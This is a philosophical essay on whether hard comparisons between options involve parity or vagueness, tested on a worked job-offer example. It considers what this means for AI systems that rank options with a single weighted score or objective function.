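The chaining argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Chang limits to cases in which people balance one consideration against another. The premise fails when a fixed rule decides what is comparable. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, so one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. An outcome that gives Ann 10 and Bob 9 is then incomparable with one that gives Ann 9 and Bob 10. Raising Ann's 9 to 10 makes the second outcome better than the first, so a small change in one respect has made the two comparable. A Pareto filter applies a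 rule of this kind, so the chaining argument gives no reason to think that the options the filter leaves unranked are on a par.

Small changes can also add up to a new kind of value. Chang imagines raising a lawyer's salary in steps from 82,000 to 515,600 dollars, which at some point puts the lawyer among the very rich. If that status matters to the comparison, the chain of raises has introduced a value that was absent at the start. Chang replies that the argument needs only one chain without such a jump, and that the sculptors provide one. This is enough to show that parity is possible, but it doesn't settle whether a given pair of careers is on a par. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, is unconvinced even by the sculptors, because the argument resembles the paradox that "proves" a single grain of sand is a heap.

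### Why parity is neither equality nor incomparability

Equality is transitive, meaning that if X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z. Parity is not, because A can be on a par with B, and B with A+, even though A+ is better than A. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, points out another reason parity can't be transitive. Parity holds in both directions or not at all, so if A and B are on a par, transitivity would take us from A to B and back again, and put A on a par with itself. But A is exactly as good as itself, which parity excludes.

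Separating parity from incomparability is harder. In earlier work Chang compared the difference between options on a par to a distance, such as the 345 air miles between London and Glasgow, which has a size but favours neither city. Carlson objects that one job can be better than another because goodness belongs to each thing, whereas distance belongs to a pair of places, so neither place can have more of it. If the difference is one of kind rather than amount, parity sounds like incomparability again.

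Carlson's alternative defines parity using only "better than". One way for A and B to be on a par is that neither is better than the other, and some third option is better than A but only just fails to be better than B. "Only just" can mean that anything better than the third option is also better than B. A job with 8 for interest and 5⅓ for security is such a third option. It beats A at every acceptable weight. It ties with B at w = 0.4 and beats B at every other acceptable weight, so any job that beats it at every acceptable weight also beats B at every acceptable weight. This definition makes parity much less mysterious, but Carlson does not argue that any options actually are on a par.

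The difference between parity and incomparability matters to Chang because she thinks a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. The woman could be justified in taking one job over the other if the jobs are on a par, but not if they are incomparable.

### A false ranking, a false tie and an invented exchange rate

Chang wrote in the New Statesman (2021) that AI treats every decision as one where either one option is better or the two are equally good and a coin flip can settle the matter. On her view, neither is true of options on a par.

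With a weight of 0.55, the system falsely ranks A above B, and this leads to other false rankings. A+ is better than A, so any sharp ordering that ranks A at least as high as B must rank A+ above B. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) shows how the same problem arises when a system infers values from choices. Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet, and taste is all that matters to her. A standard utility model infers that she finds the pie at least as tasty. She also prefers pie with whipped cream to plain pie, so the model predicts that she will choose pie with cream over sorbet. If the pie and the sorbet are on a par for her, her choice supports neither the inference nor the prediction.

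Setting the weight at 0.5 gives A and B 6.0 each. Exact equality is a strong claim, not a neutral result. If two careers were exactly equal, adding fifty cents to the salary of one would make it better, and removing fifty cents would make it worse. Chang finds it implausible that a single dollar could separate worse from better when the two careers are very different. The system is similarly sensitive to small changes. If A's interest rises from 8 to 8.01, A scores 6.005 and wins, so an employer could change the recommendation with an improvement that the woman would hardly notice.

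A weight also commits the system to an exchange rate between interest and security. At 0.55, one point of interest is worth about 1.22 points of security. The system can therefore calculate that B would be exactly as good as A if B's security were about 8.9 instead of 8, but that figure comes entirely from the choice of weight. If the jobs are on a par, no security score for B would make them equal. Even with a perfect 10, B would only tie with A at w = 0.6, so it would still not be better than A.

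A comparison can be easy even when there is no exchange rate between the values involved. Goodman notes that nobody has a unit for the enjoyment of watching television or of falling in love, yet few people would struggle to choose between them. An invented rate is therefore harmless when every reasonable rate gives the same answer, as with B and C, but misleading when reasonable rates give different answers. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang told an Oxford audience in 2025 that engineers often assign weights, check a sample of the outputs and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. That procedure can remove weights that get clear cases wrong, but hard comparisons have no correct ranking for it to find.

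### Why a stipulation doesn't close the question

A system that ranks A above B also treats the question of how they compare as closed. Chang uses a sorting game to argue that it is still open. Jack must sort things into two piles by whether a word applies to them. He knows everything relevant, and nothing of practical importance depends on the result. When he reaches Herbert, who is borderline bald, he can toss a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, Chang thinks she and Jack don't really disagree. But if Jack decides that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill decides that he wasn't, they do disagree, and each can offer arguments.

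An arbitrary answer leaves something open, which Chang calls the *resolutional remainder*. Stipulating a weight instead of an answer doesn't remove it. In another of her examples, a committee compares the philosophical talent of two candidates, and the result depends on how much weight originality gets relative to clarity. That weighting is as open to argument as which candidate is more talented. Defining a new word doesn't help either. Someone who wonders whether keeping a promise is morally better than making many people happy gets no answer from learning which is "schmorally better", where "schmorally" follows a convenient set of weights. An engineer who sets w at 0.55 has done something similar by giving "better job" a stipulated meaning.

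In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang adds that the remainder, what is left unresolved after someone stipulates an answer, is a fact about the comparison and not a feeling. Williams traced some of it to the chooser's continuing doubts after an important decision. Chang replies that a confident person can stipulate an answer and feel no doubt, yet still leave the question open. The same is true when the stakes are low: a teacher who declares at random that Timmy's finger painting is more beautiful than Tommy's hasn't settled which is more beautiful, even if nobody cares. If Chang is right, the remainder doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, so a program that sets a fixed weight leaves the question open just as a person would.

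If parity is the right explanation, declaring one job better can't settle how the jobs compare, because they are on a par, which is a fourth answer besides better, worse and equally good. Someone who learned this would have nothing more to find out about how the jobs compare, though she would still have to decide what to do. Zeller's argument about Herbert finds that reasons are left over in ordinary borderline cases too. This threatens Chang's claim that the remainder is special to hard comparisons, but it doesn't support the sharp ordering, since on Zeller's view a stipulation doesn't settle either kind of case.

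### Committing and drifting

Chang thinks that if the woman's reasons don't determine which job to take, she can rationally either commit or drift. She *commits* to a feature of one job, such as the interest of the work in A, by putting herself behind it. On Chang's account, this creates a new reason to take A, which may give her more reason overall to choose A than B. She *drifts* into A if she chooses it intentionally, for reasons that already existed, without putting herself behind any of them.

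To explain why such choices matter, Chang imagines a world in which every comparison has an evident answer. People there would only have to notice which career, home or spouse was best, and toss a coin in the event of a tie. They would never decide for themselves what they had most reason to do. Chang thinks that hard choices are where people get to do this. (She also thinks they may rationally change direction later, even at some cost, which raises further problems about series of choices.)

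Chang considers both responses rational. Goodman is more critical of drifting and cites Hannah Arendt, who thought that people who went along with the Nazis without conviction posed the real moral issue of the period. That may be true of drifting into a crime, but it hardly shows that drifting into one of two good jobs is wrong.

The system can also go wrong about commitment. Suppose the woman commits to security. B may then become the better job for her, and a system that still uses a weight of 0.55 would wrongly rank A above B. If she commits to interesting work instead, "A is better" may become true, but because of her commitment, not the weight. Cheng reports that Chang accepts that a machine might predict how someone would commit, but insists that a prediction can't replace the commitment. Even if the system correctly predicted that she would commit to interesting work, "A is better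 for you" would be false if the system reported it before she committed.

Chang's account of commitment is more controversial than parity itself. Someone could accept that the jobs are on a par but doubt that an act of will can create reasons. The false ranking, the false tie and the invented exchange rate depend only on parity, so they would remain even if her account were wrong.

### When may a machine toss a coin?

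Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, applies the contrast between parity and vagueness directly to machines. She asks when a machine may select arbitrarily on *intrinsic* grounds, meaning on the basis of how the options relate to each other. *Extrinsic* grounds include saving time or pleasing other people. She thinks that tossing a coin is intrinsically permissible in three situations:

- Under uncertainty, the machine is in effect choosing between two closed boxes.
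- If the options are incomparable, they fall outside the scope of rational choice.
- If a relevant concept is vague, the machine may tighten it in one way or another.

For Chang, a hard choice is one between options on a par, and tossing a coin on intrinsic grounds is never permissible in such a choice. She proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices and involve people in making them.

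People who explain hard comparisons by indeterminacy need not accept her claim about vague concepts. Williams, for example, thinks it callous to decide an important case by coin toss. So people can reject coin tosses for important choices without accepting parity.

The ban is also limited, because Chang allows arbitrary selection on extrinsic grounds, such as lack of time. That ground nearly always applies to a self-driving car with a fraction of a second to choose between a gentle trajectory and a brisk one, but usually not to a career adviser with weeks to spare. And since Chang lets people drift into either option, she can't object to the outcome in which the woman takes A. She objects to reaching it by a coin toss or an arbitrarily chosen weight, as though how the jobs compare made that appropriate.

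### Goodman's limit on objective functions

Goodman draws a stronger conclusion, that parity limits what AI can do. Machine learning needs an *objective function*, which reduces the good and bad aspects of a result to a single number so that an algorithm can compare results and improve. Given any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. When options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equal, so Goodman argues that no objective function can represent a hard choice. Goodman therefore rejects the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. On this view, even an AI that had "solved intelligence" could not solve problems involving hard choices.

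Goodman also criticises *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system watches what people do and infers the reward function behind it. Stuart Russell has proposed building safe AI on this idea, with machines that start out uncertain about human values and learn about them from human choices. If Chang is right, there may be no complete reward function to find. Alice's choice of pie may reflect a commitment she made as she chose, and an observer can't tell from the choice alone whether she made one. In support, Goodman cites research showing that people's preferences can reverse when an experimenter asks them to price two options instead of choosing between them. This is evidence against the idea that people have fixed preferences to discover, but it doesn't favour parity in particular, because vague values or confusion could produce the same reversals.

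The paper's main example is fairness in hiring software. One definition of fairness requires that men and women be equally likely to get a positive outcome. Another requires only that good candidates of either sex be equally likely to get one. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three conditions behind many such definitions generally can't all be met, even approximately. Goodman concludes that some of the definitions are on a par, so only people can commit to one, which a machine can then apply.

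The proof shows that designers face a trade-off, but not every trade-off is hard. Choosing between jobs B and C involves a trade-off, and B is clearly better. To show that two definitions of fairness are on a par, Goodman would have to show that neither is better for the purpose at hand and that they are not equally good. The paper relies instead on the idea that fairness is an "essentially contested" concept, one that reasonable people go on arguing about. That is evidence of disagreement, but people can disagree about a comparison without any of them finding it hard.

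Goodman's claim about representation is stronger, and the theorems about utility functions support it. But it doesn't follow that a system which maximises a number must choose badly when options are on a par.

### Can a sharp system still choose well?

If the gaps are cases of parity, a system with one acceptable weight still chooses faithfully. Chang herself thinks that a person may rationally drift into A. On this reply, the system errs only in what it reports and how it represents the comparison, not in what it chooses.

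Chang could answer that the basis of a choice matters as well as its outcome. The system takes A because A has the higher score, and that score reflects a false comparison. This criticism is fair, but it concerns the system's structure, so it doesn't refute the reply. Chang could also say that the woman has lost the chance to commit. That is a real loss, but the sharp ordering doesn't cause it, because a system that correctly recorded the jobs as on a par and then accepted A for her without asking would deprive her of the same chance.

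### Parity as permission to prefer either

A different reply accepts parity but explains it in a way that means a complete ordering need not be false. The philosopher Joshua Gert proposed that comparisons of value are claims about which preferences are rational, so "A is better than B" means that reason requires people to prefer A. *Value Relations* (Rabinowicz 2008) developed this proposal into a general account, in which A and B are on a par if and only if it is permissible to prefer A and also permissible to prefer B. They are equally good if reason requires indifference, and incomparable if neither a preference nor indifference is permissible.

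The account works with whole orderings. Rabinowicz adds two imaginary artists to Chang's pair: Mozart+, who lived a little longer and wrote another Requiem and a couple more operas, and Michelangelo+, a similarly improved sculptor. Suppose that exactly three orderings of the four are permissible, with the best at the top:

| Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart+ | Michelangelo+ | Mozart+ and Michelangelo+ (tied) |
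| Mozart | Michelangelo | Mozart and Michelangelo (tied) |
| Michelangelo+ | Mozart+ | |
| Michelangelo | Mozart | |

One artist is better than another if he ranks higher in every permissible ordering. Mozart+ is therefore better than Mozart, and Michelangelo+ is better than Michelangelo. The orderings conflict about every other pair, so those pairs are on a par.

Gert instead gave each item its own range of permissible preference strengths, and Rabinowicz shows why this fails. If the range for Mozart is 10 to 30 and the range for Mozart+ is 11 to 31, someone could permissibly give Mozart 25 and Mozart+ only 12, and prefer the worse artist. A system that stored a separate range of scores for each job would have the same defect. A's scores range from 5.60 to 6.40 and A+'s from 5.76 to 6.64. These ranges overlap even though A+ is better at every acceptable weight.

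Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, connect this model to weights. People often have no fixed exchange rate between the things they care about, and each admissible set of weights produces one permissible ordering. In the woman's case, every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a preference she could reasonably have. Hájek and Rabinowicz also call one option "almost better" than another if nearly all the permissible orderings rank it higher. Unlike "better", this relation can form a cycle, so a designer could not safely treat "almost better" as "better" throughout a long list.

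Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that someone who thinks "better" is vague can use the same set of orderings, treating each one as a way of making "better" precise. "A is better than B" is then true on any ordering that ranks A above B. On the permissibility account, an ordering is a preference, and preferring A to B isn't claiming that A is better. So a system that uses a weight of 0.55 has adopted one permissible preference, and it misleads people only if they or its designers take the ordering as a statement of what is better.

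This reply depends on distinguishing preferences from judgements. If preferring A involves judging that A is better, then anyone who prefers A to something on a par with it makes a false judgement, and it is odd to call such a preference permissible. Rabinowicz suggests that a preference may be more like a perception, in which A appears better without being judged so. In *Value Relations Revisited*, he later reinterprets a preference as a difference in how strongly someone favours each item. Rossi (2017), in *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations*, argues that none of Rabinowicz's answers succeeds, and proposes that the opposite preferences are permissible only in a relative sense.

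The objection has less force against many machines than against people. A motion planner's score makes it take one trajectory over another, but there is little reason to think the score also expresses a judgement about value. The planner's weights can therefore fairly be described as encoding "one permissible preference". But an assistant that tells the woman "A is better for you" is making a value judgement, and on this account that judgement is false because reason doesn't require her to prefer A.

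Even if the system's ordering is read as a preference, it doesn't show which rankings are rationally required and which are only permitted. It may also differ from the woman's own ordering. If she has thought it over and prefers B, both preferences are permissible, but a system that chooses A for her acts on its own preference instead of hers.

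## Are hard comparisons vague or on a par?

If a system ranks job A above job B when it is vague which is better, it has settled an open comparison, but if the jobs are on a par, it has said something false. Philosophers who argue about this mostly ask whether parity can exist at all, given that "better" has borderline cases like any other ordinary word.

Both sides start from the small-improvement test. Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, argues that the test counts against completeness only if we already have a reason to give up completeness rather than transitivity. Someone could give up transitivity instead and insist that A equals B and B equals A+, although A+ is better than A. That wouldn't save a sharp ordering, though, because numerical scores are transitive, so if A and B have the same score, and B and A+ have the same score, then A and A+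 must as well.

### The collapsing principle

Broome's best-known argument is that vagueness leaves no room for parity. It uses the *collapsing principle*, which Broome proposed for every comparative, including "redder" and "heavier". For "better" it is:

- If Y is determinately not better than X, and X is not determinately not better than Y, then X is determinately better than Y.

The second condition means that X is either better than Y or a borderline case of being better. Y isn't even a borderline case of being better than X, so X has a higher standing, and the idea is that any such advantage is enough to make X better.

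Elson works the argument through with careers. Someone compares a philosophy job with a range of banking jobs that differ only in salary. Suppose the philosophy job is on a par with every banking job that pays between 100,000 and 150,000 dollars. This zone of parity presumably has no exact upper edge, so suppose also that it is indeterminate whether the banking job at 151,000 is still on a par with the philosophy job or already better. Then:

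1. The philosophy job is determinately not better than the banking job at 151,000, because it isn't even better than the one at 150,000.
2. The banking job at 151,000 is not determinately not better than the philosophy job, because it is a borderline case.
3. By the collapsing principle, the banking job at 151,000 is determinately better.
4. So it was not a borderline case after all, which contradicts the second supposition.

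The same thing happens wherever we put the edge. Either a zone of parity has a perfectly sharp edge, so that one particular pay rise takes the banking job out of it, or there is no such zone. A sharp edge is hard to believe, so Broome concluded that hard comparisons are vague throughout. The argument doesn't rule out vague betterness, because the principle applies only to one-sided cases. In the middle of the range, it is indeterminate both whether the banking job is better and whether it is worse, so neither job has an advantage.

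### China, France and Ireland

Elson gives a counterexample to the principle in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*. A traveller prefers large countries to countries that aren't large, but doesn't care about size within either group. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. The three are equally good holiday destinations in every other respect.

Ireland is determinately not better than France, and it is indeterminate whether France is better than Ireland, since that depends on whether France is large. The collapsing principle then implies that France is determinately better. Only its size could make it better, so France must be large. Similarly, France is determinately not better than China, and it is indeterminate whether China is better than France. The principle implies that China is determinately better, so France cannot be large. The principle therefore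 leads to a contradiction, assuming only that France is a borderline case.

Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, replies that the contradiction also requires assuming that one of these countries can be better than another only if it is large and the other is not. A defender of the principle could instead say that a borderline-large country is better than one that isn't large. But Broome points out that supervaluation rules this out. On some sharpenings of "large", France is not large and is therefore only as good as Ireland, so it can't be determinately better. Gustafsson still finds the principle implausible because of a simpler case. Two cavaliers differ only in that one is borderline bald, and baldness counts against a cavalier. The borderline-bald man is clearly not the better cavalier, but it seems indeterminate whether he is the worse one.

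In a 2022 chapter, Broome accepts Elson's counterexample and no longer claims that the principle is always true, though he suggests that it may still hold in common cases. He also points out that the example contains no parity, because the only countries that are determinately neither better nor worse than France are the same size as France, and so exactly as good.

Erik Carlson proposed a repair, and Herlitz and Andersson (2018) defend a weaker version of the principle along the same lines in *A more plausible collapsing principle*. The conclusion changes from "X is determinately better than Y" to "X is determinately either better than Y or equally good". That gives the right result for France, which is determinately at least as good a destination as Ireland. But it still rules out parity with blurred edges, because the banking job at 151,000 would have to be better than the philosophy job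 or equal to it, so it couldn't be a borderline case of parity.

It is hard to find a reason to believe the weaker principle. Broome sees nothing attractive in it once the original has failed, and a believer in parity can object that it assumes the point in dispute. At the upper edge of a zone of parity, the question is whether the banking job is better than the philosophy job or on a par with it, and the weaker principle rules out the second answer without justification.

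A recent objection concerns the intuition behind both versions. Garcia and Werkmäster (2024), in *Kollapsprincipen och välsmakande färger*, apply it to plain adjectives, so that if Y is not tasty, and it isn't false that X is tasty, then X is tastier than Y. The colour green is not tasty and pancakes are, so pancakes would be tastier than green, which is absurd because a colour has no taste to compare. If "green is tasty" is instead neither true nor false, green comes out tastier than vomit, which is not tasty. Restricting the principle to things that have a taste would solve this, and Garcia and Werkmäster have some sympathy with this restriction, but they ask for an account of which differences between two things amount to an advantage. Broome's argument needs the same account at the edge of a zone of parity. Henrik Andersson, who defended the original principle in *Propping Up the Collapsing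 Principle* (2015), concluded that the debate would reach a stalemate without a better argument for the principle, and nobody seems to have supplied one since.

### Does betterness come in degrees?

Broome now puts more weight on gradation. Suppose we compare a reddish orange with each colour in a line from bluish purple at the bottom to pure red at the top. Colours near the top are determinately redder than the orange, those near the bottom are determinately less red, and those in between are unclear cases. Going up through the unclear cases, each colour seems to come closer to being redder than the orange. Vagueness explains this, because a higher colour is redder than the orange on every sharpening on which a lower one is, and on some others. If the middle range were a zone of parity, every colour in it would be determinately neither redder nor less red than the orange. They would all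 stand in the same relation to the orange, so going up through the zone would not bring the colours any closer to being redder than it.

The job offers show the same pattern. If betterness is vague, A+ comes closest to being better than B, followed by A and then A-, because the better offers beat B on more of the acceptable weights. If all three are on a par with B, parity alone doesn't put them in this order. Yet the case for A+ over B does seem stronger than the case for A- over B.

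Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, because a defender of parity might explain the degrees without vagueness. Some determinately red things, for example, are redder than others. Rabinowicz's account of parity seems to provide such an explanation. If each acceptable weight gives a permissible preference, then every permissible preference that ranks A- above B also ranks A+ above B, and some rank only A+ above B. So gradation is a problem for parity as a basic fourth relation with no further structure, but much less of a problem for parity as permission to prefer either option.

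Chang instead replies that Broome's arguments assume a smooth series of options, each a little better than the last, and that careers often don't form one. A pay rise can bring in a new value, as in her example of the lawyer, and a small improvement in one respect can make the whole career worse, because the parts of a career affect each other's value. This is a fair doubt about careers, but it doesn't help her with Mozart and Michelangelo. Her own chaining argument needs a smooth line of sculptors from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, and Broome can use the same line. Somewhere along it the sculptors stop being less creative than Mozart and start being on a par with him, and Chang has to say whether that boundary is sharp or blurred.

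### Is the chaining argument a sorites?

A *sorites* is an argument that reaches a false conclusion by many small steps, each of which looks plausible. For example, someone with one pound is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's chaining argument has the same form, with "comparable with Mozart" in place of "not rich".

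Chang had anticipated this worry and argued that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative", "less creative" or "equally creative". Elson replies that the two artists may be determinately incomparable, as Raz would say, while the zone of incomparability around Mozart has a vague boundary. Chang's premise that a small change can't make comparable things incomparable would then look compelling for the same reason that "one pound can't make you rich" does, and it would be no more reliable. If the boundary is sharp instead, one small change does make comparable things incomparable, which contradicts the premise. In that case, someone who accepts the premise has rejected sharp incomparability before the chain begins.

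Chang answers that "comparable" can't be vague unless at least one of the specific relations is vague too. But Elson's proposal seems to meet that condition, because a sculptor at the blurred edge is a borderline case of both "less creative than Mozart" and "comparable with Mozart".

Elson doesn't claim to have refuted parity. We know that the argument about money fails somewhere, because millionaires are rich, but nobody has the same independent assurance that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. For a sharp ordering, it makes little difference whether the objection succeeds. If the chaining argument fails, A and B may be incomparable rather than on a par, and "A is better than B" is false in either case. The comparison between A and B would itself have to be vague for that statement not to be false. Vagueness about where incomparability begins and ends would not be enough.

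### Do we need a fourth relation?

Elson also defends vague betterness without the collapsing principle, by asking what parity is supposed to add. Everyone accepts that ordinary words are vague, and words for values inherit some of that vagueness. Suppose a rich person who gives five pounds a month to charity is stingy, while a poor person who gives the same is not. If it is indeterminate whether a merchant is rich, it must also be indeterminate whether the merchant is stingy for giving that amount.

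Vagueness can produce hard comparisons outside ethics too. Suppose Hank has fewer hairs than Henry, and they are thin and spread over his whole head, while Henry's are thicker and form a ring. It may be indeterminate who is balder, because nothing fixes how much thickness makes up for a missing hair. Comparisons between careers seem to work the same way, with interest and security in place of number and thickness. Elson concludes that anyone adding a fourth relation has to show what vagueness leaves unexplained.

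Chang thinks the view that hard comparisons are vague leaves out the difference between like and unlike things. Vagueness arises when we draw a line in a series of similar items. If someone adds perfume to a pile of excrement one drop at a time, the smell will eventually stop being disgusting, but exactly where we say that happens is arbitrary. Choosing between banking and interior design doesn't involve drawing a line like this. She adds that a property can be vague while its comparative is not. For example, "long" has borderline cases, but "longer than" may have none.

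Hank and Henry are a problem for this distinction, because their heads are quite unlike and the comparison still looks vague. Chang could reply that the two men are on a par in baldness. She tentatively suggests something similar for the bulkiness of a bicycle and a piece of lumber, and for the redness of an orangey-red patch and a purplish-red one. But Broome uses comparisons of redness as his model of vagueness. Both sides can therefore claim the same examples, and the contrast between like and unlike things doesn't show which side is right. If Chang is right about bulkiness, however, parity is not an invention just for values, which somewhat weakens Elson's complaint.

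Her other reply is that people who disagree about the exchange rates between the components of justice hold rival theories of justice, each with arguments behind it, and are not just making a vague word precise in different ways. That seems right about justice, but it is less convincing about the woman's weights, since it is hard to imagine an argument for 0.53 over 0.52.

*On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) links parity to comparisons between unlike things by representing value as a list of numbers, one for each dimension. Job A would be (8, 4) and job B would be (4, 8), and the numbers would not be added up. This avoids inventing an exchange rate between dimensions. But B and C also lead on one dimension each, and B is clearly better than C. The lists therefore need a further rule for when a lead on one dimension outweighs a lead on another, and we can ask again whether that rule is vague.

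Chang's main positive evidence is that stipulating an answer seems to settle borderline baldness but not a hard comparison. Magnell (2024), in *Vague Disagreements*, denies that people who explain hard comparisons by vagueness have to accept the claim about baldness, which Zeller also targeted. Elson questions the contrast between the two cases with an example about university admissions. Two officers have one place left. One candidate has test scores about 5% higher, and the other has done somewhat more volunteering. In one version, the officers must admit "the best candidates". In the other, they must admit the candidate with higher scores unless that candidate has done "substantially fewer" hours of volunteering, and it is vague whether the difference is substantial. The first instruction calls for a hard comparison and the second for applying a vague phrase, but an arbitrary pick seems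 permissible in both. However, the officers have to fill the place, and Chang allows arbitrary choice for outside reasons like this. She denies only that the choice settles who is better, so the example is less decisive than it looks.

She also appeals to people's impressions of hard comparisons. In a borderline case, it seems unclear whether the word applies, whereas in a hard comparison it seems clear that neither option is better. This is partly a psychological claim, and an experiment could test it by letting people choose between "neither is better" and "it is unclear which is better". But the result would be hard to interpret. Elson notes that a borderline heap also seems to be "neither a heap nor not a heap", so people may say "neither" about ordinary vague cases too.

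### If there is one correct ordering that nobody knows

If epistemicism is true and "better" has a hidden sharp boundary, one of the woman's weights is correct, and A is better than B, worse than B, or exactly as good. *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability* (2018) argues that epistemicism implies that options that pass the small-improvement test are comparable and that no two options can be on a par. The second claim is stronger, since sharp boundaries alone would allow a zone of parity with a sharp edge.

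The collapsing principle adds nothing on this view, because every comparison is already either true or false. Chang grants that "bald" and "heap" may have hidden sharp boundaries, but finds it hard to believe that comparisons between careers do, since a single dollar would then have to make one career better than the other. Many people will share that doubt, but epistemicists can reply that a hidden boundary for "bald" sounds just as unlikely at first.

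A designer who accepts epistemicism should expect a sharp ordering to be wrong. Suppose the woman's true weight is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The five offers then have four possible correct orderings, leaving aside exact ties:

| Correct ordering, best first | True weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| B, A+, A, A-, C | below 0.476 | 38.1% |
| A+, B, A, A-, C | 0.476 to 0.5 | 11.9% |
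| A+, A, B, A-, C | 0.5 to 0.525 | 12.5% |
| A+, A, A-, B, C | above 0.525 | 37.5% |

A system with a weight of 0.55 uses the last ordering, so it has a 37.5% chance of ranking all five jobs correctly. No other weight would raise that chance above 38.1%, and more offers could only add ways for it to be wrong. When this system chooses A over B, it may well be choosing the worse job, though nobody could know that.

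Such a system would do better to assign probabilities to the orderings. It could then report that B is certainly better than C, that A+ has about a 62% chance of being better than B, and that A has a 50% chance of being better than B. Choosing by expected score, which means using a weight of 0.5, would also make sense here, because one weight is correct. A and B would then tie because the system is uncertain which job is better, so it shouldn't report that the jobs are equally good.

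These probabilities depend on whether the designer spreads them evenly over weights or over exchange rates, and more data may not improve them much. A system that learns from the woman's choices could rule out weights like 0.7, but if the exact boundary is unknowable, the system should never become confident that her weight is 0.53. If it did, its confidence would probably come from the learning method rather than from her values.

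### If some comparisons are vague and others on a par

Vagueness and parity may both occur. Chang accepts that comparisons of value can be vague, even hard ones, and denies only that vagueness makes them hard. In *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, Rabinowicz doubts Broome's argument that vagueness rules out relations such as parity, and adds vagueness to a model of value that allows them.

The job offers can illustrate how such a mixture might work. Suppose that weights from 0.45 to 0.55 are determinately permissible for the woman, that weights beyond those but within 0.4 to 0.6 are borderline, and that all others are impermissible. A new job, G, has 7.2 for interest and 3.6 for security, and it beats B only at weights above about 0.579. Then:

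- A and B are determinately on a par, because determinately permissible weights lie on both sides of 0.5.
- B is determinately better than C, because C beats B only above 0.625.
- It is indeterminate whether B is better than G or on a par with it. If 0.6 is a permissible weight, they are on a par. If the range stops at 0.55, B is better.

A system with a weight of 0.55 ranks A first of these four jobs, then B, then G, then C. Its ranking of B above C is true, its ranking of B above G is indeterminate, and its ranking of A above B is false. The scores don't distinguish these three cases, so such a system has to be judged one pair at a time.

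Even the weaker collapsing principle rules out this mixture, because B would have to be determinately better than G or equal to it. This objection is weak, given Elson's counterexample and how little independent support the weaker version has. Elson objects instead that if vagueness and parity look the same from the outside, no evidence could show that both occur, and it is simpler to believe only in vagueness. Simplicity is some reason to prefer that view, but it is a weak basis for telling the woman that her comparison of A and B is merely unsettled. It would be more cautious to tell her that her values do not determinately favour either job, which is true whether the two are on a par or "better" is vague.

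## Does one ordering do better over a series of choices?

It takes two choices to show that the woman has gone wrong, whether her values are vague or jobs A and B are on a par. Suppose that on Monday she can have either A or B, and takes B. On Tuesday A is gone, but the same employer offers A-, which is A with slightly duller work and slightly less security. She gives up B for A-, although on Monday she could have had A, which is better than A- in both respects.

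If the woman had been choosing among all three jobs at once, taking A- would have been unfaithful in choice. The philosopher Bradley applies the same standard to someone who can take a scuba holiday or a safari, each with or without an extra 50 dollars. Either holiday is permissible, but only with the money. But on each day the woman has only two jobs to choose from, and neither is determinately better than the other, so the standard allows both of her choices.

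Her acceptable weights on interest fall into three bands (leaving aside ties at the boundaries):

| Weight on interest | Ranking, best first | Monday: B over A | Tuesday: A- over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | B, A, A- | right | wrong |
| 0.5 to 0.525 | A, B, A- | wrong | wrong |
| 0.525 to 0.6 | A, A-, B | wrong | right |

Monday's choice needs a weight below 0.5 and Tuesday's needs one above 0.525, so no single sharpening supports both.

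### One of the two choices was wrong

In Broome's example, Sartre's student stays with his mother one day and leaves by a more dangerous route the next. Broome thinks that if betterness is vague, we can say exactly what went wrong. Nobody ought to choose an option over a better one, and on every sharpening, either the student's first choice or his second breaks that rule. So it is determinately true that he did something impermissible, even though it is not determinate which choice it was.

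Monday's choice is wrong on half of the range of weights, and Tuesday's is wrong on five eighths of it. These shares depend on how we measure the range, but it makes sense that Tuesday's is larger, because A- compares less well with B than A did.

Elson has argued that she therefore ought to refuse A- on Tuesday, because she ought not to make both choices and can no longer undo the first. Broome replies that what someone ought to do can change once a choice is in the past. Suppose that on Monday she had foolishly taken C over B, and on Tuesday B's employer offered her B-, the same job with security of 7.8 instead of 8. B- beats C at every acceptable weight, so she ought to take it as the best available way to correct Monday's mistake, even though she ends up with less than she could have had. Similarly, a person who regrets turning down A may take A- to reverse that decision, even though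 A- is worse than A, and Broome finds nothing wrong with doing so on Tuesday.

A system that keeps one acceptable weight cannot make the pair of choices in the table. With a weight of 0.45 it takes B on Monday and keeps it, and with 0.51 or 0.55 it takes A and would refuse A-. Whatever the weight, it never swaps a job for one that scores lower, so it never ends up with a worse version of a job it could have kept.

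A system that draws a new weight from the range for each choice can make them. If all weights are equally likely, it takes B on Monday half the time, and then takes A- on Tuesday 37.5% of the time, so it ends up with A- about 19% of the time. Each choice is faithful on its own, since each is best on some acceptable sharpening. The loss can grow if someone repeatedly offers this system the other type of job, each time with 0.2 less interest and 0.2 less security than the last version. The system accepts each offer 37.5% of the time, and ten acceptances turn job A, with 8 for interest and 4 for security, into one with 6 and 2. A system with a fixed weight would make at most one of those swaps.

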